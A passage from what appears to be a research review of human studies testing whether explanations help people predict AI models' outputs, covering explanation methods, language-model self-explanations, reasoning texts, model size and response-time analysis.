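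| Method | Film reviews | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
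| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the twenty gains are clearly different from zero. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points, with an interval from about 2 to 20, and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points, with an interval from about 1 to 18. Even these two may be due to chance, because about one result in twenty would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck if no method had any effect, and the table contains twenty overlapping results. Each combination of method and data was also tested with only about four people. Hase and Bansal ask readers to treat the results cautiously, since the wide intervals mean the other methods could also have real benefits.

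In the first round, without explanations, participants predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on the film reviews and 71% on the tabular data, when guessing would have given 50%. Their own judgement and the unexplained examples therefore gave them an advantage of 13 to 21 points over guessing, more than any explanation added.

Explanations can help people predict a model's output on some items but not others. In one item, the model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edited version changed "sucks" to "bothers" but kept the funny moment. LIME had given the positive weights to "funny" and "moment", so a reader could work out that the output would not change. Five of six predictions made with LIME or prototype explanations were right, compared with three of six made without them.

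Participants did worse on the review that produced the "bittersweet" rule. The edited sentence described a "teary" film, and the model's output changed to negative. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it gave participants no information about the edited sentence. LIME's weights were too small to suggest a change. After seeing the explanations, participants got only 7 of 13 predictions right. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods need to distinguish the factors that are sufficient for an output from those that are necessary for it.

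Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had "thought what it did". LIME and the composite method got the highest ratings on both kinds of data. On tabular data, LIME's high rating matched its gain in accuracy, but on the film reviews it was again the top-rated method and improved accuracy by only 1 point. Hase and Bansal compared the ratings with whether people then predicted correctly. On the film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range on tabular data was almost the same. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps people, although ratings and usefulness could still be related.

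### Tests with fewer controls

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested how well people could predict a model that answers questions about pictures. People predicted its answers, successes and failures better than chance, and they improved after training that familiarised them with the model. The explanations available at the time did not help. Hase and Bansal point out that this study asked for predictions on the same items that the explanations described. This overlap usually makes explanations look more useful than they are, so it cannot explain why these seemed useless. The two experiments broadly agree that familiarity with a model helps people predict it.

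Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced Anchor in 2018 and tested whether it helped people predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal object that the test did not balance its items by whether the model was correct, and that it let people skip items. An anchor covers a limited set of inputs with high confidence, so a test that lets people skip the rest favours Anchor. In Hase and Bansal's own test, which required an answer to every item, none of Anchor's gains was clearly above zero.

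Later researchers have not always adopted these controls. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) presents language models that explain their classifications by pointing to similar training examples. The researchers showed crowd workers 50 inputs from each of two datasets, with explanations of the model's decisions on those same inputs, and asked them to reproduce the decisions. Workers matched the model on 90% and 92% of items with Proto-lm's explanations, 87.3% and 90.3% with LIME's, and 42.3% and 48.7% with randomly chosen examples as explanations.

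These scores are far above Hase and Bansal's, but they are also easier to reach. The models were right on 97% of items in one dataset and almost 95% in the other. Unless the researchers balanced the items by whether the model was right, which they do not report doing, a worker who ignored the explanation and answered correctly would have matched the model about that often. The random examples are also a poor baseline. Workers who saw them did worse than chance, which suggests that the examples misled them, and almost any explanation would look good by comparison. Comparing against workers who saw no explanation, a condition that Xie and colleagues also ran, would measure the benefit better.

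For images, the largest body of evidence comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, which tested feature attributions with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a given method helped varied widely between scenarios. Hase and Bansal had also seen a method succeed on one kind of data and fail on another, but with about four people in each condition, they could not rule out chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation in the larger study, which had more than thirty times as many participants. Its researchers concluded that small improvements to attribution methods would not be enough, and that people need different kinds of information about a model.

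### Predicting a language model from its own explanations

A language model's explanation of its own answer often contains general claims that also apply to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a model's answers to those other questions are consistent with its claims. For example, if a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly", a reader would expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. In one case from the study, GPT-4, then a leading model, answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to get in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork, but answered "no" when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there.

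Their procedure had three steps. A language model wrote about ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human annotators then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Finally, the researchers put the questions to the model itself. They called the proportion of correct expectations simulation precision:

precision = expectations that match the model's answer / questions for which people had an expectation

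If annotators can infer an answer to 6 of 10 follow-up questions and the model gives the answer they inferred on 5 of them, precision is 5/6, or about 83%. In StrategyQA, the main dataset of yes-or-no questions, people could infer an answer to a little over half of the follow-up questions. Chen and colleagues also measured how varied those questions were, which they called generality, because people learn little from an explanation that only lets them predict answers to near-copies of the original question. Generality had almost no correlation with precision.

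Annotators disagreed about when an explanation lets a reader predict a model's answer to another question. For example, a model might explain that monkeys live 20 years and humans 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict whether the model would say turtles outlive sharks, because it reveals a method of comparing lifespans, while others thought it wasn't, because it doesn't mention turtles or sharks. To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues told annotators to treat the task as a logic problem and decide whether the explanation entails an answer. Annotators could fill gaps with ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores, but had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant. They also had to answer at least 9 of 11 questions correctly in a qualifying exam. Even so, kappa between annotators was only about 0.50.

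Precision on StrategyQA averaged about 80%, with 77% for GPT-3.5, an earlier and weaker model, and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Precision changed little whether the model wrote its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought) or justified the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

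An average of 80% means about one expectation in five was wrong, which Chen and colleagues treat as a serious shortcoming. But it does not show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered about 76% of the original questions correctly. If they did about as well on the follow-up questions, a person who knew the true answers but read no explanations would have been right almost as often as the annotators. Hase and Bansal's balancing would have shown whether the annotators were learning from the explanations or relying on the true answers.

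Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. The correlation between plausibility and precision was close to zero (0.01 to 0.02), although raters agreed moderately well with one another about plausibility (0.38 to 0.39). This is stronger evidence than Hase and Bansal's null result, because the raters' agreement shows that the ratings were not pure noise. Companies train language models partly on people's approval, and Chen and colleagues infer that such training may not make a model's explanations more useful for predicting its output.

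### More confidence than accuracy

Hong and Roth tested how well people predict a model's answers without seeing its explanations, a baseline that Chen and colleagues had left out. They recruited 28 student volunteers, from bachelor's to doctoral level, most of whom used language models regularly. In the first phase, participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) gave and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a sentence or two about how they had decided. In the second phase they also saw the robot's explanation. Participants who had no idea still had to choose yes or no and mark their confidence as low.

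Three language models each wrote 100 follow-up questions freely. Another four sets of 100 questions each followed a rule: replace a key word, change a quantifier such as "all" to "some", add a relevant fact, or reverse an assumption behind the question. Overall accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634.

That gain of 2 percentage points is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. If we treat the two phases as separate samples of 700 independent answers each, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +7 points. Comparing answers item by item could narrow the interval, but accounting for repeated answers from the same 28 people could widen it. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their small sample limits their power to detect small effects.

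According to the paper's abstract, explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". Human accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points in five of the seven sets, did not change in one and fell by 2 points in the other. The paper later calls the improvement "modest and uneven", which is a better description of the human results. The abstract's claim fits the language models that took the same test as judges, which improved by about 15 or 30 points depending on their strength. But the judges were allowed to decline to guess, and each refusal counted as a mistake. Much of the weaker judge's improvement came from answering more often once it had an explanation. Requiring an answer to every question would remove this kind of effect. The judge's predictions matched the participants' on about 60% of items in both phases, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2 if each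 side answered "yes" half the time.

The type of question affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. On questions with a changed quantifier, people were right 82% of the time before seeing any explanation. On questions with a reversed assumption, they were right only 36% of the time before seeing an explanation and 40% with one. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so participants had firm expectations that were regularly wrong. One possible reason is that Hong and Roth's instructions gave "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a typical way to reason, while the model may often have kept its original answer.

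After reading the explanations, participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but their accuracy barely improved. The rise in confidence matters more in practice, because someone who feels sure how a system will behave has less reason to check it.

Hong and Roth found four patterns in the reasons participants wrote. In one, explanations helped because they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. For example, one participant read that some programmes provide free or reduced-price lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that, according to the model, few US students were guaranteed lunch at school. In another, the follow-up question was so similar to the original that people had already predicted the answer correctly, and the explanation only confirmed their guess.

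Many of the failures fit the other two patterns. In one, the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation did not cover. One participant noted that an explanation depended on "all conditions" aligning, and was then unsure whether the model would still think that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 once a condition had changed. In the other, a persuasive detail led a participant to replace a sound guess with a wrong one. For example, an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. Participants wrote their reasons just after deciding, so the reasons may partly be rationalisations, but they show which parts of an explanation people noticed.

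### Reading a model's reasoning

Newer language models, called reasoning models, write out a long series of steps before answering. A reader might expect these steps to reveal how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested one part of this expectation in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, which examined whether people can tell which earlier sentences a later sentence depends on.

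The researchers took reasoning texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 school-level maths problems. To find which earlier sentences a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write the next sentence again. They switched off randomness in the model's choice of words, so that only the deletion could cause a change. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the original depended on the deleted one. Another language model judged whether the meaning differed, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 200 of its judgements by hand.

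Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. They saw a model's reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick the one whose removal would change the target sentence. As a hint, they also saw how the model would begin the target sentence if that earlier sentence were removed. The highest scorers received a bonus.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 80 people, the 95% interval runs from about 27% to 31%, so the group did only slightly better than chance. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific background nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but these shared answers were correct only about 40% of the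 time.

People scored 37.8% on texts by DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9%, which is below chance, on texts by Qwen-3. Something in Qwen-3's texts evidently led readers to the wrong sentences.

In one example, the problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts its next one by considering what it should find first. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem and contains the figure of 60 metres.

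Levy and colleagues conclude that models use language in a way that is foreign to people, and that researchers should investigate reasoning texts instead of taking them at face value. People's poor scores show that they cannot predict how the text unfolds sentence by sentence. They might still predict the final answer well, which Levy and colleagues did not ask them to do. In the example, deleting the filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but the figure of 60 metres was still in the text, and the model might well have used it a sentence later and reached the same answer. The problems were also easy, and results could differ on problems hard enough that the answer depends on the reasoning.

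### Expecting a model to succeed

People often need to predict whether a model will be right without needing to predict its exact answer. For example, someone who sees a chatbot solve a physics problem may decide to trust it with her accounts. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them its response to a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such pairs of judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

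For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to the first did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the second, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs where it would. BERT, a small language model, was much better at predicting which pairs would change people's beliefs than a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. By BERT's estimates, a wrong answer was more likely to change a belief than a right one (46% of the time against 32%). Seeing a model fail an easy question tended to lower people's expectations of it on a harder one, while seeing it succeed made little difference.

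Vafa and colleagues then compared the expectations with what eight real language models could do. A more capable model can serve people worse. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who correctly sees that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions, and all its answers will be right. She may reasonably assume that the stronger model can also do basic calculus. If she divides her questions equally among the three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

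They scored each expectation with this formula:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. People earn credit for confidence when the model is right and for doubt when it is wrong, and α sets how much the doubt counts. Setting α = 1 counts both equally, which suits someone who uses the model whenever she thinks it is more likely than not to be right. Setting α = 99 suits someone who uses it only when she is at least 99% sure, since 99 / (1 + 99) = 0.99. The researchers then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1.

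With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569, but at the 99% threshold it scored lowest, at 0.379. At that threshold almost all the weight falls on the questions the model gets wrong, so the score means that people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed. Such overestimates can happen when a model fails a question similar to one it got right. Llama 2, for example, correctly tracked the positions of football players as they swapped places, but failed an almost identical puzzle about which people had become more optimistic.

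The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the headline result suggests. At the 99% threshold, the eight models' scores range only from 0.379 to 0.392, and each is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs in this comparison are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, so any bias in BERT affects the scores. The survey is direct evidence that people generalise from a single answer in predictable ways. Models have also changed greatly since 2024, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's beliefs about them to change with experience.

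### How wrong a prediction is

Most of these tests mark each prediction as right or wrong. That works for yes-or-no questions but loses information when a model chooses among many options, because a prediction that is close scores the same as one that is far off. Right-or-wrong scoring also makes many items useless for comparing explanations, since almost everyone gets the easy ones right and almost nobody gets the hard ones right.

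Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, tried out a scoring method that Koujalgi and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. It applies to systems that assign a value to each possible action:

loss in value = value of the action the system chose − value of the action the person predicted

Researchers can score a prediction by its loss, which is the system's own estimate of the value of its choice minus its estimate of the value of the choice the person predicted. Suppose a game-playing program rates each square by its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. It plays on a square rated 40, and two other squares are rated 38 and −20. A person who predicted the square rated 38 has a loss of 2, and one who predicted the square rated −20 has a loss of 60. Right-or-wrong scoring would mark both as wrong. If two squares tie for the highest value and the program picks one arbitrarily,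 a person who predicted the other has no loss. For a model that approves loans above a threshold score, the distance from the threshold could measure the size of a mistake in a similar way. Predicting "approve" for an applicant 5 points short is a smaller mistake than predicting it for someone 50 points short.

Hamid and colleagues recruited 69 people with no background in AI to watch a program play an extended version of noughts and crosses and predict its next move 17 times. Thirty-four of them saw the original explanations of its play, and 35 saw a revised version. The two groups appeared to differ on only one of the 17 predictions when these were scored as right or wrong, but they differed on six when the score was loss in value.

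The researchers used the six differences to find a fault in the revised explanations, which included a list of the program's five best options for its previous move. Over a third of the people who saw the list praised it in their comments. The list helped on three of the six predictions, where the game was developing as before and one of the five options was still a good guess. On the other three, the opponent's latest move had changed the situation, and people who chose from the outdated list made worse predictions than people who had never seen it.

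Hamid and colleagues identified the six differences by looking at plots, so some may be chance variation across 17 comparisons. The method also needs a system that puts a value on every option, and those values may be poor. A person who predicts a better move than the one the program makes can incur a large loss because the program undervalued the better move. This is appropriate when the aim is to predict the program, but a large loss does not necessarily mean that the person would have played badly.

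## Speed, accuracy and the size of the model

Most of the prediction tests described so far compared one kind of explanation with another, or with none. Researchers can also enlarge a single kind of model or explanation in controlled steps and record how quickly and correctly people use it at each size. These experiments show which kinds of complexity take people the most effort to handle, and test the common assumption that people do better with small models whose workings they can see.

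### Longer rules, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system was using them to recommend meals or, in a second version, medicines to aliens. Participants knew nothing about aliens' preferences, so they had to rely on the rules. One rule might be to recommend dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy or the alien was grumpy, and a dictionary on the screen listed which foods counted as dairy.

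Separate experiments varied three aspects of the rules:

- **Length.** The set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- **New concepts.** Lage and colleagues call these "cognitive chunks". Each is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, and a set had 1, 3 or 5 of them. Some sets gave the combination a name, and others wrote it out each time. In the loan example, the bank could define "stretched" as "a debt ratio over 40% or two late payments" and write rules about stretched applicants, or it could repeat the whole condition in every rule.
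- **Repeated terms.** The same condition appeared in 2, 3, 4 or 5 places.

Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change that answer. After each question they rated how hard the explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). The table shows the estimated effects, with the range across the meal and medicine versions.

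| Change to the rules | Effect on response time | Effect on rated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 to 1.2 s | +0.05 |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 to 2.4 s | +0.12 |
| One more concept | +5.9 to 6.0 s | +0.18 to 0.25 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −7.9 to −13.0 s | −0.12 to −0.23 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 to 1.9 s (not significant) | +0.06 to 0.07 (not significant) |

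Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of new concepts on time was statistically significant in both versions. The effects of length were significant in only one, and the paper's text and table differ on which one. Designers of decision sets have often tried to reduce the overlap between lines, which amounts to reducing repeated terms. Lage and colleagues suggest that they should worry more about length and new concepts.

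Naming a concept slowed people down. This was the most surprising result, because a name might be expected to save effort, as an abbreviation does. Lage and colleagues suggest that people were slower because they had to read two lines, the definition and the rule that used it, instead of one long line. They also suggest that highlighting the relevant terms might remove the delay.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to aim for accuracy first and speed second, so people probably spent extra time on hard rules until they got them right. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy was much lower. This result therefore applies to people who can take as long as they like, and a doctor with one minute might make more mistakes with longer rules. The type of task did affect accuracy, which was lowest on counterfactual questions. People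 also rated those questions about a point harder than simulation in two of the three experiments.

Difficulty ratings mostly rose with response time. This may be because people know which explanations are easy to use, but the participants were online workers on a fixed payment, so quicker questions also paid more per hour. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the pattern in the ratings.

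The analysis covered only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because many failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the tasks. Because the rules on the screen contained everything needed for an answer, the experiment measured how easily people can apply an explanation, not whether an explanation teaches them how a model behaves on cases it does not cover.

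### Counting the steps

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) looked for a measure of size that works for different kinds of model, and counted the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. In a decision tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and making the comparison. The end of the path adds two more, so a path through five questions takes 17 operations and a path through ten takes 32. The count can therefore differ between two inputs to the same tree.

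The study recruited 1,000 people online to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a probability) and a small neural network with three hidden units. For the last two, a worksheet broke the calculation into multiplications and additions. Participants first worked out the output for one input. They then saw the input with one value changed and gave the new output without a worksheet. The inputs were balanced so that guessing, or repeating the first answer, would be right half the time. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

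| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did better than chance on everything except the changed input to the neural network, where they were right 54% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing. They took longer as the number of operations increased for all three models, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. According to the abstract, accuracy fell as operations increased, but the detailed results show a clear fall only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that the range of operation counts may have been too narrow to reveal a trend in the other two models.

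They also note that people struggled with models of more than about 100 operations, but only neural networks were that large. The difficulty could come from the number of steps or from the kind of model, and separating the two would require testing a tree or a regression of the same size. A wrong answer in this experiment may also be just an arithmetic mistake. The test comes close to Lipton's strict sense of simulatability, in which a person carries out the model's calculation, so it gives little evidence about whether people could learn from experience to predict a large model's behavior.

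### Apartment prices with visible and hidden workings

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its features and weights were either shown or hidden. All four versions gave the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed. A fifth group had no model. Every participant could see all eight facts about each apartment.

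The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced three outcomes:

- **Simulating the model.** The error was the gap between the person's guess and the model's prediction. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model had the smallest errors. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model had the largest, larger even than people who saw no workings at all.
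- **Following the model.** The measure was the gap between the model's prediction and the person's own final estimate. People would have done better to adopt the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, so following it closely was an advantage. Yet people who saw the simple, visible model followed it no more closely than people with the complex, hidden one. The researchers had chosen the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a smaller effect may have escaped them.
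- **Noticing mistakes.** The last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without considering the number of bedrooms, so it priced them far too high. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the workings stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who did not. On the one with two, the gap between estimate and prediction did not differ significantly, but people who saw the workings made worse estimates of the actual sale price.

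The three outcomes therefore rank the presentations differently. The visible two-feature model was the easiest to simulate, but people did not follow it more closely, and showing the workings made the model's mistakes harder to correct. In the first experiment, participants were slightly more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not act on that confidence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that nobody can measure interpretability directly. Researchers can change properties of a model and record what people then do, but they should not expect one outcome to substitute for another.

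A second experiment with 750 new participants divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people from elsewhere. It replicated all three main results, though the difference in confidence disappeared.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a standard measure from research on how people take advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

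If someone first says $1.0 million, the model predicts $1.4 million and she settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the model's prediction. Again, people gave the simple, visible model no more weight than the complex, hidden one. But this time, seeing the model's workings did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes. They had priced every apartment before they saw the model, which may have led them to notice the odd layouts.

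The fourth experiment tested that idea with 800 people, using only the two-feature model. Half saw a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings again stayed closer to its bad predictions than people who didn't, but with the message there was no significant difference between the two groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues interpret this as information overload, in which the numbers distracted people from the apartment.

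That explanation fits the eight-feature model better than the two-feature one, which shows very few numbers. Alternatively, people who saw the model's price for a bathroom may have adopted it as their own. A pilot study supports this: people who saw the two-feature model's workings made estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, and the researchers suspected that they had absorbed its weights. The warning message would help in either case, because it tells people to think again about the detail that the model handles badly.

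### Analysing response times

Response times can't fall below zero, but a distracted participant can take ten minutes, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side. Suppose five people predict the loan model's output in 10, 12, 14, 16 and 98 seconds. The mean is 30 seconds, though four of the five took 16 seconds or less. The median, the middle value, is 14. Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back into seconds gives about 19. Logarithms compress large values, so the slowest time counts for less than it does in the mean but still has some effect. None of these measures is always best. Some researchers argue against using medians for small samples, because sample medians tend to come out too high when the data are skewed.

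Researchers also exclude answers that probably do not reflect the task. Very fast answers are usually guesses, which are right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Very slow answers suggest that the participant was distracted. When Levy and colleagues analysed response times in their study of reasoning texts, they removed answers given in under five seconds. They also removed answers that took longer than the upper quartile plus three times the distance between the quartiles, which are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the times fall. With quartiles of 20 and 50 seconds, the limit would be 50 + 3 × 30 = 140 seconds. The two rules removed 289 of 4,000 answers, or 7%.

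Berger and Kiefer (2021), in *Comparison of Different Response Time Outlier Exclusion Methods*, tested ten ways of handling outlier response times on simulated data, where they knew which times were genuine. Leaving all the outliers in distorted the statistical tests most. Cut-offs based on the standard deviation distorted them little, while some other methods often produced differences that did not exist. But the simulated tasks took less than a second or so, and a cut-off suited to them would be useless for explanations that people study for a minute. *Estimating the proportions and latencies of reaction time outliers* adds that the response times of genuine and distracted answers overlap, so any cut-off in that analysis misclassifies some answers. The best protection is to choose the exclusion rule before seeing the results, as Levy and colleagues did by preregistering their analysis plan.

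Lage and colleagues also subtracted each person's average time, so that a slow reader did not make one set of rules look harder than another. They timed only correct answers, which excludes wrong guesses but can hide difficulty. If the people who take longest on a confusing explanation answer incorrectly, the average includes only the faster people, and the explanation looks quicker to use than it is.

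### Why speed alone misleads

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, note that it sometimes makes differences in either speed or accuracy impossible to interpret on their own. Some researchers therefore combine the two. The best-known combination is the inverse efficiency score:

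inverse efficiency score = average time of correct answers / proportion correct

One way to combine speed and accuracy is to divide the time people take by the fraction of answers they get right, so a lower score is better. Suppose people with explanation A take 20 seconds and are right 80% of the time, and people with explanation B take 15 seconds and are right 60% of the time. Both scores are 25 (20 / 0.80 and 15 / 0.60), so the explanations look equally good.

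Two explanations can lead to the same number of correct answers a minute without being equally good for most purposes. For example, one group might answer 80% of questions correctly with explanation A, while another answers 60% correctly with explanation B. If the questions have two possible answers and people either know the answer or guess, the first group knew 60% of the answers and guessed half of the rest correctly, while the second knew only 20%. If wrong answers take about as long as correct ones, both groups might give 2.4 correct answers a minute, but the group with explanation B would also make 1.6 mistakes a minute, compared with 0.6 for the group with explanation A. That difference would matter to a bank that uses the explanations to check loan decisions.

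The scores match because time and accuracy both fell by a quarter. *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* (Vandierendonck, 2021) shows that multiplying both by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged. James Townsend and Gregory Ashby, who introduced the score, warned against using it when a trade-off is likely. There is also evidence that the score mostly reflects time. In *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, a study of tests of people's sense of number, it correlated much more strongly with response time than with accuracy.

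Other scores first put time and accuracy on a common scale. Liesefeld and Janczyk defend one of these, the balanced integration score, as a way to control for trade-offs that differ between groups. In Vandierendonck's simulations, it was unaffected only when gains in speed exactly balanced losses in accuracy, and every score he tested reacted to more realistic trade-offs. His remedy is to show each person easy and hard conditions in random order, so that a decision to hurry affects all the conditions about equally. Lage and colleagues did this with their rules. It is harder when an explanation teaches people something about the model that they will remember in the next condition. Experimenters then need separate groups, and should report time and accuracy side by side.

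### Slow answers and careful thought

Researchers cannot tell from response time alone whether a person is being careful or is confused. Someone who takes 40 seconds over applicant D in the loan example, whose score is exactly 60, may be checking her arithmetic or may be lost. The drift-diffusion model, a widely used theory of decisions, distinguishes the two cases. It assumes that a person accumulates evidence until there is enough for one answer. A cautious person requires more evidence, which makes her slower and more accurate. A person with poor evidence is also slower, but makes more mistakes.

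Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, accept response time as a possible stand-in for effort, but they call it problematic to label quick choices intuitive and slow ones deliberate. Slack and colleagues also had to interpret quick answers, because people answered the second question, about a changed input, much faster than the first. The researchers took this as a sign that people were reasoning from their earlier calculation instead of running the model again. This is plausible for decision trees, where 77% of answers were correct, but many people may have guessed for neural networks, where accuracy was close to chance.

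Evidence that longer thought helps is also mixed. Levy and colleagues found no benefit in their study of reasoning texts. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares how long people and reasoning models spend on the same puzzles. The models tended to reason longer on puzzles that took people longer, although the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30). People and models differed in whether their longer attempts succeeded. Neither study forced anyone to slow down, so people may have spent longest on the questions they were most likely to get wrong, which could hide a benefit of extra time. To find out whether time itself helps, researchers would have to set it, for example by making one group wait a minimum time before answering.

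### Checking a language model's reasoning

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent example of speed and accuracy results that agree. Its 125 participants each checked ten solutions to school maths problems, judging whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each person saw one of four formats: ordinary text, text shown one step at a time, lines resembling program code, or a diagram linking the quantities.

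| Format | Errors found | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 s |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | about 60 s |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | about 60 s |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 s |

The diagram group was both faster and more accurate than the text group, so its advantage is clear without a combined score and can't be explained by a trade-off between speed and accuracy. But the three new formats also added a summary of the problem and gave each variable its own colour, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. The colours may matter, because Lage and colleagues had suggested that highlighting could remove the slowdown caused by splitting an explanation into named parts, and the formats used by Zhou and colleagues split the reasoning into parts without slowing people down.

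The errors were also inserted deliberately, and nine in ten solutions in the pool contained one. A participant who assumed that every solution had an error would usually have been right, although she would still have had to find it. In ordinary use, most solutions to problems this easy are correct, and people may check them less carefully.

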